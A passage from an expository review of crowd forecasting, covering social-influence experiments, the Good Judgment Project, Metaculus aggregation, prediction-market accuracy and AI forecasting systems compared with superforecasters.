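*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) called the Zurich result surprising because earlier experiments had found that feedback improved estimates. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, suspected that the effect depended on who could see whom. They recruited 1,360 people online. In 13 networks of 40 people, each person saw the average guess of four neighbours. In another 13, one central person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's guess. People in eight control groups of 40 saw no one else's guesses.

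Each person answered four or five questions, such as how many sweets were in a jar or what percentage of people in a photograph wore hats, and could revise each answer twice. The table gives the error of the group's mean, measured in standard deviations of the first guesses.

| Group | First guess | Third guess |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Evenly connected | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central guess on the same side of the mean as the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
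| Central guess on the opposite side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Influence reduced the average error in 12 of the 13 evenly connected networks, by about 11% overall. The spread also fell, from 0.96 to 0.55, so a crowd can lose much of its diversity and still become more accurate. In the centralised networks, the result depended on which way the central person pulled the group, and that person could help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 80, a central guess of 150 is further off than the mean but still pulls it in the right direction.

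The evenly connected networks improved because less accurate people revised their guesses more than accurate people did. Suppose the truth is 100, four people guess 100, 110, 130 and 160, and all of them see the mean, 125. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the mean stays at 125. But if only the two least accurate people do, the mean falls to 120. Becker and colleagues found that, among people whose guesses were equally far from their neighbours' average, those with larger errors tended to revise more, with a correlation of 0.25.

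These findings are compatible with the Zurich findings. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 groups of twelve in each condition, so the lack of a significant improvement doesn't rule out an improvement of 11%. They also judged the groups by the geometric mean, whereas Becker and colleagues' main results concern the ordinary mean. The shape of the network alone can't explain the difference, because nobody in Zurich had a privileged position.

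Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, proposed that the first guesses matter as much as the network. They modelled a group with one influential member as

collective estimate = ω × that member's guess + (1 − ω) × mean of all guesses,

where ω is 0 if everyone has equal influence and 1 if a single person decides. In data from four published experiments with 2,885 people, equal influence gave smaller errors when the first guesses roughly followed a normal curve. When a few guesses were far too high, as in Zurich, concentrated influence did better. The reason is that wild guesses dominate the mean, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be one of the few wild guessers. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a related conclusion from simulations, in which the crowd's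 initial accuracy and diversity determined whether influence helped.

Concentrated influence is still risky. Suppose nine people correctly guess 100 and a tenth guesses 1,000, so that the mean is 190. If ω is one-third, the estimate moves a third of the way from the mean to the leader's guess. It falls to 160 if the leader is one of the nine and rises to 460 if the leader is the tenth person. A leader chosen at random therefore improves the estimate nine times out of ten but doubles the average squared error. In their theoretical model, Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often the estimate improves, and they acknowledge that other measures can give different answers.

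People who arrive early can have the same disproportionate influence as a central member. In one condition, Simoiu and colleagues showed each person the crowd's median so far, or its three most popular choices. This lowered the share of multiple-choice questions that the crowd got right from 72% to 67%. When the first three people, who were shown no answers, happened to start badly, the crowd recovered only if later people saw just the three latest answers. The evidence on numerical questions is mixed. Showing the median lowered the crowd's average rank from 66 to 63 but reduced its average error from 22% to 19% of the true value.

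### Betting on the favourite

A shared bias can make a crowd wrong even when its members judge independently, and the wording of a question can bring out such a bias. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, studied this over a season of American football, during which fans wagered more than $20,000 on their predictions. The fans bet against a point spread, a handicap on the stronger team. With a spread of seven points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than seven.

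Simmons and colleagues used point spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was usually the better bet. The crowd still chose favourites more often, even when bettors knew the spreads were unfair to favourites. The bias grew during the season, even as bettors gained experience. The researchers blamed faulty intuition. Bettors could easily tell which team was stronger, so they probably answered the easier question of who would win instead of which team would beat the spread.

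A majority vote makes such a bias worse. If each of 1,000 independent bettors has a 60% chance of picking the favourite, the majority will pick the favourite almost every time. Simoiu and colleagues, citing the same research, describe a fantasy football league in which thousands of people collectively predicted the favourite in over 90% of games, although favourites and underdogs were equally likely to beat the spread.

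When Simmons and colleagues asked for the expected margin of victory instead, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. An estimated margin can be turned into a bet by comparing it with the spread, so the new question drew on the same knowledge but made the spread harder to ignore.

### The Good Judgment Project

The largest experiment on crowd forecasting began in 2011, when IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, sponsored a four-year tournament in predicting geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed the project's data in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024). The four seasons lasted about nine months each and together produced 482 questions with known outcomes, half of which stayed open for at least 82 days.

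The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, most of them men. They completed about two hours of tests and about an hour of online training. The project then randomly assigned newcomers to different systems. Some traded in prediction markets with play money. Others joined forecasting polls, which collect stated probabilities from many people and combine them by a formula. Poll members worked either alone or in teams that could discuss the questions but did not have to agree. Everyone in these comparisons took the training, so the comparisons can't show how much it helped.

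After each season, the project invited the top 2% in each condition to become superforecasters, ranking poll participants by Brier score and market participants by earnings. Atanasov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that superforecasters working in teams were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

The formula for combining a poll's forecasts had three steps:

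- It discarded old forecasts. In the fourth season it kept only the latest 20% from ordinary teams and the latest 73% from superforecasters, who needed less pruning.
- It took a weighted mean of the rest. The weights depended mainly on past accuracy, and also on how often people updated, how long they spent on the site and how they did in the tests.
- It extremized the result p by calculating pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which is the same as multiplying its log-odds by a. The factor a was 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters, so a mean of 70% became about 78% or 75%.

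The project set these values from earlier seasons, before it knew the new outcomes. Both factors exceed 1, which fits the theory that averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious. The factor for superforecasters may be lower because more of what they knew overlapped.

The method differs greatly from Galton's "one vote, one value". In ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one, and people who had not recently updated their forecasts could have no vote. Galton wanted a figure that a majority would accept, while the tournament rewarded only accuracy.

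Results from the fourth season, which had 136 questions, show how much selection and the formula contributed. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2. On yes-or-no questions, they are twice what they would be on the 0-to-1 scale, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5.

| System | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
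| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters made the biggest difference. It reduced the error by about 20% in markets and 23% in polls combined with the full formula, although each superforecaster crowd had fewer than 140 members and each ordinary crowd had over 400. The formula reduced the error by about 11% for ordinary teams and 6% for superforecasters. A simple average of superforecasters' forecasts was more accurate than the full formula applied to everyone else's. So was every pair of superforecaster teams that Atanasov and colleagues tried, with only 24 to 28 people in each pair.

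Both kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated, but the superforecasters were better at discrimination. They gave clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not.

Selecting people for their past accuracy can only work if skill lasts. Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's errors on different kinds of estimation task, but a tournament ranks people on many related questions. Among ordinary forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, rankings in one season correlated with rankings in the next at 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. These correlations are high enough to make a forecaster's record informative, although many people's rankings still changed a great deal.

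The comparison probably overstates the effect of selection. Superforecasters also attended workshops and worked with other very good forecasters, and nobody randomly assigned ordinary people to the same treatment. Removing the top 2% also weakened the crowds they competed against. The 20% to 23% is therefore the effect of the whole superforecaster programme, including the selection of accurate people.

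### Markets against polls

The differences between markets and polls were much smaller. In the fourth season, polls with the full formula scored 0.015 better on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier work by Atanasov and others had found that team polls clearly beat prediction markets, but those markets had a different design.

In the earlier design, a continuous double auction, traders can only buy from and sell to one another. If few people are interested in a question, a trader with useful information may find nobody to trade with, and the price stays where it was. The later markets used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price according to a formula:

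price of "yes" = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares traded, and b controls how fast the price moves. The project set b at 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market raised the price from $50 to $59.87.

In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either markets with an automated market maker or double auctions. Over 147 questions, the markets with the automated market maker scored 0.211, 14% lower than the double auctions' 0.245. The double auctions did worst on questions that had few traders or had opened recently, as one would expect if the problem was a lack of trading partners.

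Even in the better markets, prices were not extreme enough. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices by 1.32, the factor already used for their polls, improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156. Most of the remaining gap between the markets and the polls therefore came from extremizing only the polls.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of teamwork, because the poll members could talk to one another while the traders worked alone. The superforecasters were also not randomly assigned to markets or polls, and most of those who could choose stayed in the polls. The traders used play money and competed for places on a leaderboard, so their results may not carry over to markets where people risk real money.

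## Forecasting platforms in use

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, goes back to 1968 and is one of the longest records of pooled forecasts outside experiments. Every quarter, a panel of about 35 economists predicts indicators such as GDP and unemployment for the current quarter and the next four. Like the competitors in Plymouth, they do not see one another's figures.

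Using almost 10,000 of the panel's forecasts, Reia and Fontanari found that the mean was more accurate than every member in under 2% of cases and more accurate than most members in under 70%. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, extended the work to 15,455 forecasts of 20 indicators. They also compared the average percentage errors with those of ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates a series from its past values.

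| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Most accurate economist each time | 15% |
| Median of the panel | 19% |
| Mean of the panel | 20% |
| Economist picked at random | 22% |
| ARIMA model | 31% |

The 2% figure is less poor than it sounds, because one of 35 economists will usually land very close to the truth, if only by luck. If the mean had the same chance as each economist of being the most accurate, it would come first about one time in 36, or 2.8%. The most accurate economist is also known only afterwards, so nobody could have had the 15% error by choosing a forecaster in advance. A more useful comparison is with an economist picked at random, whose average error is reduced by about a tenth by using the panel's mean.

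That gain is small, probably because the economists tended to err in the same direction. When Reia and Fontanari replaced them with simulated forecasters who had no bias, the crowd beat most of its members almost every time. They also found that the real panel's mean tended to be less accurate when the economists disagreed more, presumably because they disagree most about the hardest questions.

The median always beats at least half the panel, because if the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further away. A crowd can therefore beat half its members and still be badly wrong. The panel's mean came within 5% of the truth in 58% of cases and missed by more than 10% in 28%. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari suspect that crowds have a reputation for great accuracy because people selectively notice and retell the successes.

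### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can state probabilities for future events without betting on them. It combines these probabilities into a Community Prediction, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. This weighted median is the value that splits the total weight of the forecasts in half.

According to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), the weight of a forecast is e^√t, where t is its rank from oldest to newest. If 100 people have current forecasts on a question, the newest forecast has about 8,100 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest 12 have about half the total weight. If the newest 13 are all 80% and the other 87 are all 60%, the plain median is 60% but the weighted median is 80%. The rule lets the Community Prediction follow the news quickly, but a few recent forecasters can outweigh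 everyone else.

Metaculus uses this median for yes-or-no questions. For numerical questions, it averages the forecasters' whole probability distributions. It leaves out forecasts by bots unless a user asks for them. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't sway later ones. Once it is visible, forecasters can see it before they forecast, so their forecasts are not independent.

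Unlike the Good Judgment Project's formula, the Community Prediction does not give more weight to accurate forecasters or extremize the result. Until November 2024, Metaculus also published the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by a statistical model of their skill. On questions that closed in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, hardly better than the Community Prediction's 0.108.

Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* says the Community Prediction is much better, on average, than most forecasters. By Metaculus's count, it has ranked among the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. This is compatible with the economists' record, since Simoiu and colleagues' crowds also ranked much higher over many questions than on single ones. Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the Community Prediction placed at the 99.5th percentile in a large public tournament in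 2023 and at the 97.7th in 2024, though a company promoting its forecasts has a strong incentive to choose flattering examples.

### How trading produces a price

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading prediction markets, let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, as the Iowa Electronic Markets do.

Suppose sellers are offering 100 contracts at 60 cents, 200 at 63 cents and 500 at 68 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 65% chance expects to gain 5 cents on each contract at 60 cents and 2 cents on each at 63 cents. She buys those 300 and stops, because she would expect to lose money at 68 cents. Her purchases raise the lowest asking price from 60 to 68 cents. Someone who thinks 68 cents is too high may offer to sell for less, and the price keeps moving until nobody who disagrees with it is willing to risk more money.

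Unlike an average of everyone's opinions, the resulting price depends on how much each trader stakes, so one person with $10,000 can outweigh a hundred people with $10 each. Someone who agrees with the current price has no reason to trade, whereas on Metaculus her forecast would still count.

### A million questions

In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a study in the journal *PNAS* of about one million questions with known outcomes from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, a market that uses play money. The questions covered twelve subject areas and periods from hours to years. According to the abstract, which the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the forecasts were well calibrated overall, but closer analysis revealed systematic overestimates or underestimates in some "highly consequential areas".

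*The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, drew the bolder conclusion that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract says only that the forecasts contain meaningful information and were informative in aggregate.

Good calibration overall can hide errors that cancel out. If political events priced at 70 cents happen 80% of the time, and an equal number of sporting events at the same price happen 60% of the time, the two groups together look perfectly calibrated. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found similar variation in 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, how well prices matched outcomes depended on the subject and the time left until the outcome. Someone using a single price therefore needs to know how well prices for similar contracts have matched outcomes.

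The economics writer Nicholas Decker objected in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026) that good calibration doesn't show that forecasts are informative. Like the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, a market that gave every team a 50% chance in a sport without draws would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Decker prefers the Brier score, which statisticians can split into three parts by grouping together all the forecasts with the same probability:

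Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall, so it is higher when forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of all the events that happened.

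The table compares Decker's uninformative market with one that declares every winner certain and is wrong about 1% of games.

| Market | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always certain, wrong 1% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The second market is slightly less well calibrated but far more useful.

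Real markets did well on Decker's test too. Their prices consistently beat the other forecasts he tried, except for sports betting odds, which also come from markets. On geopolitics, they beat ViEWS, a system developed at Uppsala University to forecast deaths in armed conflict. But he could not tell how much the markets add to public knowledge, because he did not know which forecasts people would otherwise have used.

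### The informed minority

Even if prices are accurate, most traders may have contributed little to their accuracy. Roberto Gomez-Cram, a finance researcher at London Business School, and three colleagues examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that traded about $13.8 billion between 2023 and 2025. In his summary, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, he attributes most price discovery (the movement of prices towards the right answer) to about 3% of accounts. These accounts react to news first, and their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes. The other accounts do most of the trading but don't make prices more accurate.

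Profit alone can't identify the skilled accounts, because among 1.72 million some will make a lot of money by luck. According to The Jerusalem Post, the researchers compared accounts' profits with the results of 10,000 simulations of their trading in which the outcomes were random. An account that did a little better than chance on a thousand bets would stand out, but one that made a fortune on a single long shot might not, since that bet would also pay off in many of the simulations. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts beat this benchmark.

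The researchers then checked the accounts against a separate set of events. Of the accounts classified as skilled, 44% qualified again, compared with about 10% of investment funds in a similar test. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money. Skill on Polymarket therefore lasts much longer than luck would, although most accounts that seemed skilled did not qualify again.

These results count against the idea that a market works by averaging out the errors of a large and mostly ignorant public. They fit better with Perry-Coste's suspicion that Galton's crowd was full of experts. But 3% of 1.72 million is still more than 50,000 accounts, whose owners may well have different information. The results don't show how many informed traders a single market needs.

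One reply is that the majority pays for the accuracy. Apart from fees, one trader's gain is another's loss, so equally well-informed people could not expect to profit by trading only with each other. Gomez-Cram agrees that the majority's losses fund the informed minority. On this view, the accuracy depends on the losing traders' money, which makes research worth the effort, rather than on their opinions.

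A test in Decker's article bears on this reply. People who win a bet on Polymarket often spend the winnings on the kinds of markets they already trade in. If the winners of an election bet also tend to bet on New York's weather, the weather markets receive extra money for reasons unrelated to the weather. Decker used such windfalls to estimate the effect of extra money and found that, in the short run, it changed neither prices nor accuracy. This suggests that simply adding money won't improve a price, but it doesn't refute the reply, since the prospect of a larger market may still lead traders to invest in better forecasting methods, as Decker thinks likely.

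### Flu and measles

If accuracy depends on informed traders, markets with few of them should do poorly. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, tested Polymarket's forecasts of flu hospitalisations and measles cases in the United States. The weekly flu markets typically attracted $15,000 to $25,000 in trading, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 presidential election.

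For flu, they compared 16 weekly markets with FluSight, a forecasting project run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which many research teams submit forecasts and the CDC combines them. The markets ranked in the bottom quarter of the individual models and lost to the combined forecast. A weak forecast can still be worth having if it contains information that the others lack, so Dudley and Magdaleno mixed the two:

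mixed forecast = α × FluSight + (1 − α) × market.

They then searched for the α that gave the best score. On the Brier score it was 1, which means that any weight on the market made the forecast worse. (One of their three scores favoured a small weight on the market, but the improvement was negligible.)

For measles, an ARIMA model that used only past case counts beat the markets in all four months of the comparison, from January to April 2026. Traders could have run the same model and added whatever they learned from the news. Some traders didn't even use the published counts. The flu contracts were on a cumulative total, which cannot fall, yet traders in the first market put almost 8% of the probability on totals below the one already reported.

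Dudley and Magdaleno believe that their method favoured the markets, because it included prices from after the rival forecasts came out. But they averaged each market's score over the whole time it was open, so any prices from before the rival forecasts came out would have disadvantaged the markets. The sample is also small, covering one platform and one season. The winning flu forecast was itself a combination of many teams' forecasts, so the result is little evidence against pooling.

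### One missed forecast

On the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*).

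When a candidate priced at 95 cents loses a primary, the upset does not prove the forecast wrong, but it is some evidence against the markets. Suppose candidates at that price really win only 80% of the time. An upset is four times as likely under this hypothesis, at 20% instead of 5%. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 5% chance before the primary should now give it about 17%. Only the results of many similar races could show whether the markets' prices are accurate.

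Grigera Naón mentions two other recent misses, in Los Angeles and Kentucky, where the markets gave the losing candidates about a 75% chance. If the forecasts were calibrated and the races independent, all three favourites would lose only about 0.3% of the time. But these races made the news because the favourites lost, and the calculation ignores races the favourite won.

The same caution applies to the markets' successes. Much of their reputation comes from the 2024 presidential election, when Polymarket's price on the eve of the vote implied about a 55% chance for Donald Trump and Kalshi's about 52%. A 55% forecast that proves correct earns a Brier score of 0.20, only a little better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. In Wisconsin, the polls also pointed to an easy win for Hong, so traders who relied on them would have shared the pollsters' error, no matter how many traders there were.

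### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete with human crowds, and many of them also combine several forecasts, as a crowd does. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

In July 2026, Cassi's system led ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, had probably caught up with the superforecasters' median forecast. Half the test's questions are generated from databases, such as economic and conflict statistics, and the other half come from forecasting platforms and markets. Cassi's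 was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the platform and market questions.

The evidence for parity was that the institute could not statistically rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure was about 15%. Noisy data can produce such results even when there is a real difference, so the results support "likely parity" better than exact equality.

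Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The institute had to use statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts, and acknowledged that the method becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous contest, since any single round soon goes out of date.

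Its other main objection is that an AI system can be about as accurate as the market by copying the market price, without adding anything to it. An earlier analysis by the institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

Combining an AI forecast with the market price can show whether the forecast adds anything, as Dudley and Magdaleno's mixture did for the flu markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested this with an AI system on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system alone was slightly less accurate than the market, but the combination was more accurate than the market alone, so the system's forecasts reflected information, or a way of using it, that the price did not.

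Metaculus avoided both problems in a tournament from January to April 2026, in which people and bots answered the same 99 questions and the bots could not see the people's forecasts. It compared the median or average forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots, which it had chosen by their results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question that resolved "yes", the bots' score was

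100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

In Metaculus's tournaments, bots averaged −20 against professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, a deficit small enough that it could easily be due to chance. If the professionals gave the correct outcome a 70% chance, a bot would score −20 by giving it 57% and −1.25 by giving it 69%. Most of the gap had closed by spring 2026, although Good Judgment cited the tournaments as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin".

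Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because the professionals could already read one another's forecasts and comments and so had less to gain from averaging.

A team of the best two bots beat the best single bot, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. The larger teams included weaker bots, which can explain the decline. Correlated errors may explain why adding bots stopped helping so early. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the language models' errors had a correlation of 0.39. If the bots' errors were equally correlated, an unlimited number of equally good bots would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Those models were judging answers instead of forecasting events, so the correlation may differ for forecasting bots.
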